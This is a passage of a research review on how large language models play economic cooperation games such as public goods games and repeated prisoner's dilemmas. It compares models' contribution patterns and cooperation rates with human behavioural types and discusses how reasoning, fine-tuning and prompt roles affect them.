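Instruction-tuned models contributed more than base models in the first round, apparently by about 5 tokens out of 20. This was the largest effect on first-round contributions, and Teo suggests that instruction tuning gives models a cooperative starting point. But some of the gap may come from a difference in prompt format. The instruction-tuned models answered a question, while the base models completed a text that broke off at "Round 1: participant P1 places".

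Larger models did not give significantly less at the start, but they gave less in rounds six to ten. Small models gave more under the competitive wording than under the cooperative one, while large models gave less, so the wording had no overall effect. Teo takes this difference as a sign that only the larger models understood what the wording implied.

Contributions in St. Gallen fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens over the game. The models' contributions, averaged over the other settings, rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round at every model size. The few combinations of settings in which contributions fell all used the 3B model with the competitive wording, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round.

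Teo proposes that a model retrieves a fixed way of playing for a broad category of game and does not revise its expectations as the rounds pass. The instruction-tuned 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game had ten rounds. Yet it kept up its contribution in an announced final round at every temperature but one. Both results fit the explanation, but the flat contributions are weaker evidence, because four copies that match one another closely would stay level even if they did update their beliefs. Teo wrote a prompt to elicit predictions of what the others will give next, but reports no beliefs that could show whether the model revises its expectations.

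In another version, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. This option raises final contributions by about 12 tokens in people, but it lowered them slightly in Teo's models at every size. The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished generous players more than stingy ones, while the 32B model did the reverse. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve small open-weight models and found a similar failure, with punishment significantly lowering final contributions in four of the nine models that had enough data.

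### GPT as the second mover

The second player in a sequential prisoner's dilemma faces a contribution table with only two rows, one for cooperation by the first player and one for defection. Bauer, Liebich and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding GPT's hidden 'rationality' of cooperation*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this game with human partners. According to Bauer in *GPT cooperates more than humans, finds research*, GPT chose a move as first player, estimated how likely a person was to cooperate after each of its possible moves, chose a move as second player, and explained its choices.

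The table gives second players' cooperation rates from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE's *Artificial intelligence GPT behaves more cooperatively than humans in decision-making situations*.

| Second player | After cooperation | After defection | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 69.5% | −4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 93% | 68.5% | +24.5 |
| People | 47% | 16% | +31 |

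GPT-4 cooperated far more than people did, but its replies depended slightly less than theirs on what the first player had done. GPT-3.5 cooperated slightly more with defectors than with cooperators.

If each draw is treated as a pair of replies, one to a cooperator and one to a defector, these rates also limit the possible mix of types. GPT-4 cooperated with 93% of cooperators and 68.5% of defectors. These add up to 161.5%, so at least 61.5% of the pairs must contain two cooperative replies. That leaves between 24.5% and 31.5% for conditional cooperators, who cooperate only after cooperation. GPT-4 was therefore mainly an unconditional cooperator in this game. The same calculation for people gives 31% to 47% conditional cooperators and at most 16% who always cooperate. For GPT-3.5, the share of conditional cooperators could be anywhere from zero to 30.5%.

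The researchers also compared the choices with two models of human motives. Pure self-interest could explain the behavior of 26% of the people but at most 2.5% of GPT-4's decisions and 0.5% of GPT-3.5's. In the other model, players value fairness and efficiency as long as they don't end up worse off than their partner. The institute reports that this model explained 97% of observations for GPT-4 and 84% for GPT-3.5. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the table, because a player who cooperates with a defector ends up worse off than that partner, and both versions of GPT cooperated with defectors more than two thirds of the time. The condition may be looser in the formal model than in the institute's summary.

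The researchers have since become more cautious. In 2023 they wrote that GPT was more rational than people and had a "strive of self-preservation". In *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo and again found the model more cooperative and more optimistic than people. They concede that, on the surface, GPT may be a poor surrogate for human decisions, although its choices still fit a model of preferences that explains most people's choices.

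### Five models in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) collected conditional choices from newer models. The models played a repeated game in which two players choose at the same time. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The researchers labelled the options L and R in the prompt, stated what both players had done in the previous round, and asked for a single letter. They asked each model 50 times for its first move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

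| Model | First round | Both had cooperated | Only the other had defected | Only the model had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

The fifth model, GPT-5, followed a strategy between those of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It cooperated in 27 of 50 answers after it alone had defected.

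After cooperating themselves, all five models looked like conditional cooperators. They cooperated again if the other player had also cooperated, and mostly or always defected if the other player had defected. After defecting themselves, the models differed. Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated more often if the other player had cooperated, a pattern known as generous tit-for-tat. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated whatever the other player had done, while GPT-4o always defected. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated in 1 of 50 answers after the other player's cooperation but in 21 of 50 after mutual defection, the opposite of conditional cooperation. Its strategy resembled "win-stay, lose-shift", in which a player repeats a move that gave a good payoff and changes one that gave a bad one. Assigning a type therefore requires measuring how a model responds to its own last move as well as the other player's.

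These replies also don't show whether the models want to repay cooperation, since even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating in a repeated game. Pal and colleagues calculated that if the game never ended, no opponent could earn more against any of the five strategies than that strategy earns against itself. With a 1% chance of the game ending after each round, this held only for the strategies of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B.

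The researchers then varied the payoffs to test whether the strategies respond to incentives. At one extreme, players gave up nothing by cooperating, and at the other, mutual cooperation gave them no higher payoff than mutual defection. GPT-5 adjusted most clearly. It was forgiving when cooperating required little sacrifice, cooperated less as the sacrifice grew, and almost always defected when the sacrifice was very large. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy until cooperation no longer benefited the pair, and even then switched only to copying the other player's last move.

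Small changes in the prompt could also change the strategy. When Pal and colleagues replaced "several rounds" in the original prompt with the probability that the game would end after each round, Llama 3.3 70B became unforgiving, like GPT-4o in the table, whether that probability was 1% or 50%. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always defected. Their prompt listed the cooperative option, L, first. Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two options lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. A tendency to pick the first option could therefore account for some of the cooperation in the table.

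The models also played ten rounds against copies of themselves and against one another. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected in the last round, where defecting yields a higher score whatever the other player does. The other four models missed this gain, much as Teo's 32B model usually did.

### Other kinds of conditional answers

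A few studies ask models for plans without using a contribution table. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses a six-move game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The prompts ask for a choice at each of the six moves. This resembles the strategy method, but a player reaches a later move only if every earlier move was a pass. The plan shows how long a model keeps cooperating but not how it would respond to a defection, because a defection ends the game.

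Models can also write out a whole strategy as a computer program. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) had them do this for a public goods game in which each program receives, after every round, the number of opponents that cooperated. The models described one representative program as a conditional cooperator with forgiving punishment, and another as an "adaptive threshold exploitation" strategy. The prompt asked for a strategy with a particular attitude, so these labels partly repeat the prompt. The method is still promising because a researcher can run such a program on every possible input and obtain a complete schedule without sampling noise.

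Bin Tareaf's benchmark of August 2026 compares models with published human results, but it has no contribution table. It includes conditional cooperation only as a human reference and as a simulated player. The closest equivalent to a contribution table is its test of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Bin Tareaf gave each model nine offers from 10 to 50 points. In one version, a responder who rejected an offer got nothing. In the other, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, and so gained by refusing any lower offer. Only one of twelve models, a small reasoning model, rejected the offers below 40 and accepted the rest in this second version. Two moved their thresholds partly in the right direction, two moved them the wrong way, and Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. Schedules from small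 models may therefore fail to reflect the payoffs even when they look orderly.

### Types seen so far

| Type | Contribution schedules | Conditional replies in two-player games | Direct play only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | rising average in Qwen 2.5, but no classified draws | Llama 3.3 70B; a minority of GPT-4's replies | several models with scripted partners |
| Free rider | none | mainly when told to win or exploit, or when cooperation costs a lot | o1-mini, Qwen3-32B |
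| Unconditional cooperator | none | most of GPT-4's replies | possibly Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B |
| Hump-shaped contributor | none | not measurable with two choices | three models in a collective-risk game |

Almost all the evidence for free riders comes from observed play. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models, with or without reasoning, consistently defect in dilemmas played only once. They may do so because they are free riders or because they expect the other player to defect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), the reasoning model o1-mini kept giving little in a repeated public goods game when the researchers changed the endowment, the return and the cost of punishment, while Llama 3.3 70B kept giving a lot. A round counts as free riding in this study if the agent gives 5 tokens or fewer. This measures how often agents give little, but does not show that an agent would give nothing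 even if the rest of the group gave generously.

Constant giving is equally ambiguous. In Bin Tareaf's public goods game, groups of Qwen3-4B and groups of Qwen3-8B gave all 20 tokens in the first and last rounds. An unconditional cooperator would do this, but so would a player that matches the contributions of three copies of itself, if all four start at 20. Labels also carried over poorly from one game to another. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, despite its full contributions in the public goods game. Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95% of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma but gave only 3 tokens at the start of the public goods game and none at the end.

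No study appears to have reported a hump-shaped contribution schedule from a language model. Huynh and colleagues found the nearest pattern in three models playing the collective-risk game, where the group's target could explain it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that models have no such type, because two-player games with two moves cannot reveal a hump and Teo's slopes could hide one. Otsubo and colleagues also argue that players with this strategy cannot sustain cooperation in pairs, so any advantage it has must come from larger groups, where almost nobody has collected schedules from models.

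### The spread within one model

A single model's answers usually vary much less than those of a group of people. In the table from Pal and colleagues, 14 of the 20 entries are either 0 or 50, but the researchers had deliberately chosen settings that make answers nearly deterministic. Bin Tareaf used a temperature of 0.7 and still found little variation. In five of eleven models, the group's average first contribution was the same to within rounding across thirty runs. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) also cites earlier research showing that language models' strategies are more concentrated than people's.

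A model can match the average human contribution without matching how much people's contributions vary. First-round contributions in eight of Bin Tareaf's eleven models were close to the human average of half the endowment. Qwen3-14B reached that average by giving 10 tokens every time, whereas the human average comes from a mixture of large, small and zero contributions.

The variation between models is much larger. Average first contributions in Bin Tareaf's experiment ranged from 3 tokens to all 20. Teo found that combining differently configured models raised a measure of relative spread from 0.109 for a single configuration to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. Such a pool can still have the wrong mix of types, because the measure doesn't show whether the added variation comes from free riders, matchers or players who always give the same amount.

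## How profiles differ by model, training and prompt

Differences between models could come from the developer, the model's generation or size, training in reasoning, fine-tuning for moral behaviour, or the role the prompt assigns. Researchers have examined each of these, but they have nearly always measured how much a model gives on average rather than its contribution schedule.

How much a model contributes depends on both its contribution schedule and what it expects others to give, so a model that gives little may be a free rider or a conditional cooperator with low expectations. If a new version of a model gives 2 tokens where the old one gave 10, its schedule may have changed, or only its expectations. Studies that vary the partner's behaviour can partly separate these explanations, even without a contribution table.

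### Cooperation rates in 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest of these studies. In it, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three four-player public goods games with returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and three other group dilemmas. The prompt showed all earlier rounds and stated the total number, usually ten. There was no system prompt, and the labels and order of the options varied at random.

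The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition. In coordination games, for example, they made matching choices in 62% to 85% of rounds. Their cooperation rates varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Models that cooperated more did not ask for less when bargaining over a fixed sum, so the cooperation rate does not measure a general willingness to concede.

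The table shows each model's cooperation rate, in percent, both overall and right after its partner cooperated or defected. The last column gives Affonso's label for how the model responded to its partner.

| Model | Overall | After cooperation | After defection | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 92.8 | 4.5 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.9 | 91.7 | 4.1 | strict reciprocator |
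| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.4 | 90.4 | 4.1 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 88.7 | 8.8 | strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 83.6 | 0.3 | grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 77.5 | 2.8 | grudge-holder |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 1.5 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 67.2 | 18.3 | moderate reciprocator |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 49.4 | 70.7 | 7.4 | strict reciprocator |
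| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 68.5 | 5.1 | strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 39.3 | 67.9 | 3.7 | strict reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 38.5 | 62.9 | 5.6 | strict reciprocator |
| Ministral 14B | 37.5 | 48.3 | 24.1 | moderate reciprocator |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 | 50.7 | 22.8 | moderate reciprocator |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.8 | 0.4 | grudge-holder |
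| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 | 54.8 | 8.8 | moderate reciprocator |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5 | 54.0 | 11.1 | moderate reciprocator |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 26.5 | 50.1 | 6.6 | moderate reciprocator |
| GPT-5.3 | 23.0 | 34.0 | 1.8 | weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 | anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 15.1 | 35.0 | 5.9 | weak reciprocator |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 12.5 | 6.1 | unconditional defector |
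| GPT-5 Mini | 6.3 | 10.5 | 2.8 | unconditional defector |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | unconditional defector |

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. With each model weighted equally, the average cooperation rate is 60% for Anthropic, 35% for Google and 30% for OpenAI. But rates vary widely within a developer, spanning 52 points among OpenAI's models and 48 among Google's. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variation among the 25 rates, while seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Anthropic's four larger models stand out, with rates within 2.5 points of one another. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's method of training models on written principles may be responsible, but concedes that comparing finished models cannot identify the cause.

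The models also faced different partners. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The nine larger models played only the scripted strategies. As a result, a partner's cooperative move preceded 72% of Claude Opus 4.6's moves but only 50% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. If Haiku had kept its own response rates but faced Opus's mix of partner moves, it would have cooperated in about 51% of these rounds instead of 37%, closing 14 points of the 32-point gap between the two models. The correction is rough because a tit-for-tat partner cooperates more with a model that cooperates more.

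### Generation and size

Cooperation fell across successive versions of OpenAI's smaller models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models it rose, from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in 2.5 and 56.8% in 3.

Neither trend holds across all of the developer's models. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, more than twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 20 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The paper's headline figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold decline in cooperation to 1.5%, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which differ in both generation and size. A company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from 50% to 94% of rounds. This is a large increase, but much smaller than the 33-fold increase in defection that Affonso describes for this upgrade.

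Size is more clearly linked to how models respond to partners. In the GPT-4.1 family, models cooperated more after a partner cooperated than after it defected, by 71 points for the full model, 57 for Mini and 29 for Nano. Mini and Nano met the same kinds of partner, so at least those two can be compared fairly. Teo also found that slopes in Qwen 2.5 rise with model size. However, Gemini 3 Flash responded slightly more strongly than Gemini 3 Pro, and Llama 3.3 70B, though much larger than Ministral 14B, cooperated more after defection than after cooperation. Size seems to strengthen the response mainly within a family of models that share most of their training.

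### Six patterns of response

Affonso describes four patterns of response in the main text and adds two intermediate ones in the supplement. The thresholds are:

- Strict reciprocators cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection.
- Grudge-holders also exceed 60% after cooperation but stay below 3% after defection.
- Moderate reciprocators respond in the same direction and cooperate at least 40% of the time after cooperation, but miss one of the strict thresholds.
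- Weak reciprocators cooperate 20% to 40% of the time after cooperation, and less after defection.
- Unconditional defectors stay below 20% after cooperation and below 10% after defection.
- Anti-reciprocators cooperate more after defection than after cooperation.

GPT-4.1 cooperated after only 1.5% of defections, so by these thresholds it should be a grudge-holder, yet the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. The name "grudge-holder" is also doubtful, because the category would include a perfect tit-for-tat player, which never cooperates right after a defection but forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. To detect a grudge, researchers have to check whether the model keeps defecting after its partner cooperates again.

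The two conditional rates are more useful than the labels because models with similar overall cooperation rates can respond differently to cooperation and defection. Six models cooperated in 35% to 40% of rounds. Among them, Ministral 14B cooperated after 48% of cooperative moves and 24% of defections, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated after 63% of cooperative moves and almost never after a defection. Of the 25 models, 21 cooperated at least 20 percentage points more often after cooperation than after defection, including several with low overall rates. GPT-5 Nano is the best candidate for a free rider because it cooperated with hardly anyone.

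### The final round

In the last of ten announced rounds, a player's choice can no longer influence what the partner does next, so this round is the part of a repeated game that most resembles a contribution table for a single round. In the experiments Affonso cites, people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of final rounds.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
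| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso sorts models into three types by how they play at the end of the game: those that still cooperate in most final rounds, those that cooperate until round 9 and then stop, and those that hardly ever cooperate. The first type, which includes three of the Claude models, may value cooperation for its own sake, though Affonso acknowledges that these models may instead fail to reason backwards from the end of the game.

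The models' cooperation in the final round could still depend on the partner. If Claude Opus 4.6 kept to its usual rates, cooperating after 92.8% of cooperative moves and 4.5% of defections, it would cooperate 56.9% of the time in round 10 if about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round 9, which is plausible for this mix of scripted partners. Based on this play, Claude Opus 4.6 might look like a conditional cooperator in a contribution table and Gemini 3 Pro like a free rider, although both reward cooperation for most of the game. Only an actual contribution table could confirm this prediction.

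### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models often give less than comparable models that answer at once. The clearest evidence comes from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), which tested four pairs of models, one with reasoning and one without, asking each model 100 times per game. In its public goods game, each of four players keeps or contributes a whole endowment, and the return is 0.5. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to another. The table shows the percentage of cooperative answers in the first two games and the average share given away in the third. The first number in each cell is for the model without reasoning.

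| Pair | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma | Dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96, 20 | 95, 16 | 49.6, 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100, 2 | 96, 3 | 47.3, 29.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 23, 0 | 3, 0 | 48.8, 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99, 93 | 100, 96 | 41.0, 32.1 |

The Claude pair best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the same model answers with and without it. This pair shows the smallest drop in cooperation in the public goods game. The other pairs may differ in more than reasoning. But when Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in 15 steps, its cooperation in that game also fell, from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by almost 58%. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The steps may therefore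 have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

The dictator game helps interpret these drops because it doesn't involve beliefs about the other player's choice. The model o1 gave nothing in only 16% of dictator games but refused to contribute in 80% of public goods games. DeepSeek V3 gave away almost half of its endowment as dictator, yet cooperated in 3% of prisoner's dilemmas. Purely selfish models would have kept everything as dictators too. These models may have expected the others to defect, or they may have recognised defection as the standard solution to a famous game. A contribution table with a stated belief would help distinguish these explanations.

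### Mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four, using all five possible combinations. Each combination played a ten-round game 100 times, and in the prompt Li and Shirado told the players only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o players kept cooperation extremely high, while groups of four o1 players cooperated about 20% of the time throughout. The all-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as the all-o1 groups.

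In mixed groups, the two models' contributions converged over the rounds. GPT-4o contributed less, especially when there were several o1 players, and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%, and overall cooperation ended below 50%.

Since o1 gave more in generous groups, it was not a strict free rider. Its behaviour looks more like conditional cooperation with a low starting point. The steady 20% in groups of four o1 players also fits this reading, because players that roughly match one another stay near where they started. The evidence is indirect, since selfish players may also give in repeated games and Li and Shirado did not ask either model what it expected.

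### Reasoning effort and sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* used a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among its members.

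| Model | Average contribution | Decisions of 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
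| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

All five reasoning configurations contributed less than the four ordinary models. But o3-mini's average contribution rose across its three levels of effort. High effort mainly made its answers more extreme, with 66% of contributions at 15 tokens or more and 30% at 5 or fewer. The researchers ran o3-mini at high effort and o1-preview only once each, so neither average is precise.

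The models also differed in how their contributions changed over time. The four ordinary models became more cooperative, while o1-mini's contributions fell towards zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about the same amount, often 10 tokens. Contributions from o1-preview and from o3-mini at high effort fluctuated. The constant contributions could again come from unconditional cooperators or from copies that match one another.

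Letting agents choose their group changes their incentives, which makes these levels harder to compare. For each token it contributes, an agent gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, when all seven agents share a group, 0.8 when the group has two members, and 1.6 when it is alone. The group without sanctions also removes the threat of punishment. o1-mini chose that group 72% of the time, so part of its low average could come from the conditions it selected. A fixed table with a fixed return avoids this problem.

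Reasoning has a weaker effect on newer models in repeated games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of Affonso's rounds without thinking and 39.3% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate fell from 28.5% to 26.5% with thinking. The gap between each model's responses to cooperation and to defection changed by less than one point. DeepSeek R1 cooperated more than V3 but responded less to its partner. Reasoning seems to lower cooperation most in single games, where there are no future rounds to consider.

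### Why models defect once and cooperate repeatedly

*CoopEval* tested more recent models in single games: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. All of them nearly always defected. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, about half the time in most games but only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. Since Gemini 3 Flash defected even without reasoning, reasoning cannot be the only cause of low cooperation.

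GPT-4o cooperated 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's public goods game but only about 20% of the time in *CoopEval*'s, although a contribution returned half of its value to the contributor in both. The prompt may explain much of this difference, since *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own total points. The two studies also differ in group size, and *CoopEval* made GPT-4o reason step by step. Huynh and colleagues similarly found that stating a selfish goal stopped two models from paying when there was no risk. A player that cares only about its own points should defect in a single game whatever it expects the others to do, so defection under such prompts is evidence that a model follows instructions rather than evidence of its default type.

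The same goal can lead to cooperation when the game repeats. In *CoopEval*'s repeated prisoner's dilemma, each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points per round and mutual defection gave each 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 3. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever, always cooperating scores an average of 10 points (5 × 2). Defecting from the start scores an average of 7, with 3 points in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected later rounds. A purely selfish player should therefore cooperate with such a partner.

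The models mostly cooperated more when the game was repeated. On a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates, average earnings in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 0.10 in the single game to 0.77 in the repeated one. In the three-player public goods game, they rose only from 0.03 to 0.33. Each player in that game has to rely on two partners, and GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round. When partners changed every round but could see one another's records, earnings in the public goods game reached at most 0.17. The models justified most decisions by their own payoff, which is consistent with cooperating to earn more.

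The same model can therefore cooperate often in repeated games and free ride in single ones. Gemini 3 Flash defected in *CoopEval*'s single games but cooperated after 84% of its partners' cooperative moves in Affonso's repeated games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern less well, because it still cooperated in 32% of Affonso's final rounds when it had no stated goal. Its defection in *CoopEval* may therefore be due more to the instruction it was given.

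### Fine-tuning for moral behaviour

Fine-tuning experiments come closer to isolating a cause, because the researcher starts with one model and decides what to change. Tennant and colleagues trained a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026), which builds on their work, gives the reward as

reward = game payoff + α × moral score of the action

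where α sets the weight of the moral score. The choice of score determines which schedule the training favours. A penalty for every defection favours an unconditional cooperator. A penalty only for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated favours a conditional one. Both raise cooperation with friendly partners, so a researcher has to test the trained model with defectors to see which type it has become.

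According to *MoralReason* (2025), Tennant and colleagues used utilitarian rewards, which judge an action by its consequences for everyone, and deontological rewards, which judge it by a rule. The trained model carried its behaviour over to similar games. *MoralReason* argues that the training and test games were too alike to show that the model had learned a general principle. A contribution table would be a harder test, since a model trained to choose between two moves has never had to decide whether to match a contribution of 12 tokens or give only 6.

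*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* compares a reward for moral actions with a reward for moral reasoning, which another language model scores. Each condition adds only one of these rewards to the payoff, so any difference between the trained versions should come from the type of reward, apart from chance differences between training runs.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of correct choices in the sequential prisoner's dilemma instead of on rewards. One version learned the choices of a purely self-interested player and the other those of a morally motivated player. The researchers calculated both sets of choices from economic formulas and gave both players the same beliefs about others, so any difference between the sets reflects preferences alone. The fine-tuned models may still form different beliefs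 in a new game, so a later test should ask for their beliefs again.

### Roles in the prompt

A role in the prompt can change both how much a model cooperates and how it responds to its partner, without any training. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2024) showed this with three versions of the now outdated GPT-3.5. Phelps and Russell wrote three role descriptions for each of four stances. One of the competitive roles, for example, was a ruthless equities trader. A control group received a neutral role or none. Each simulated participant played a dictator game and six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with scripted partners.

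| Stance | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Share given as dictator | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 67% | 44% | 6.2 |
| Cooperative | 62% | 38% | 6.8 |
| Control | 56% | 18% | 3.7 |
| Selfish | 41% | 5% | 2.8 |
| Competitive | 34% | 3% | 2.2 |

The last column compares the June 2023 version's cooperation with two tit-for-tat partners, one that opens with cooperation and one that opens with defection. An odds ratio of 6.8 means that the odds of cooperating (the chance of cooperation divided by the chance of defection) were 6.8 times as high with the partner that opened with cooperation. The cooperative role therefore made the model more responsive as well as more generous. But it did not make GPT-3.5 a strict reciprocator, since participants with this role cooperated about as much with a partner that always defected as with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection.

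The same role also had different effects across model versions. In the altruistic role, the two earlier versions were generous mainly with cooperative partners, whereas the November 2023 version cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. In the selfish role, the two earlier versions responded to their partners' behavior, but the November 2023 version did not. A prompt that produces a conditional cooperator in one version may produce an unconditional one in the next.

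*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) used prompts that placed the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game in explicitly moral situations. Models often did not make the moral choice, particularly when it reduced their own payoff.

Llama 3.3 70B behaved differently across three studies. It gave 18.7 of 20 tokens in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and played like a forgiving reciprocator in Pal and colleagues' study. In Affonso's study, it cooperated in a fifth of rounds, and more often after defection than after cooperation. The studies used different games and partners. Pal and colleagues also always listed the cooperative option first, while Affonso shuffled the order. Any claim that a developer or training method produces a certain type has to account for differences this large within a single model.

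### A comparison that would isolate training

To measure the effect of one stage of training, a researcher needs checkpoints, copies of a single model saved before and after that stage. Each checkpoint should fill in the same contribution table, give an unconditional contribution and predict what the others will contribute. The test should also include the returns of 0 and 1.2, because training could change how well the model follows the payoffs.

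The prompt format differed between the base and instruction-tuned models in Teo's comparison. Researchers can avoid this confound by giving both checkpoints the same unfinished text to complete, then testing the tuned one again with a normal question. If a reasoning model can also answer without reasoning, running it both ways separates a lasting effect of training from the effect of reasoning longer about one answer. A third checkpoint, given the same amount of extra training on unrelated text, shows whether any further training would have changed the schedule.

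The researcher can then divide the change in contributions into two parts:

effect of the schedule = new schedule at the old belief − old schedule at the old belief

effect of the belief = new schedule at the new belief − new schedule at the old belief

Suppose the old checkpoint gives exactly as much as it believes the others will give. Its stated belief is 12 tokens, so it gives 12. The new checkpoint gives half as much as it believes the others will give. Its stated belief is 6 tokens, so it gives 3. At the old belief of 12, the new schedule yields 6, so changing the schedule first attributes 6 of the 9 lost tokens to the schedule and 3 to the belief. Changing the belief first reverses these amounts, and averaging the two orders assigns 4.5 tokens to each. If the unconditional contribution differs from what the table predicts at the stated belief, as it often does in people, the researcher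 should report that gap separately.

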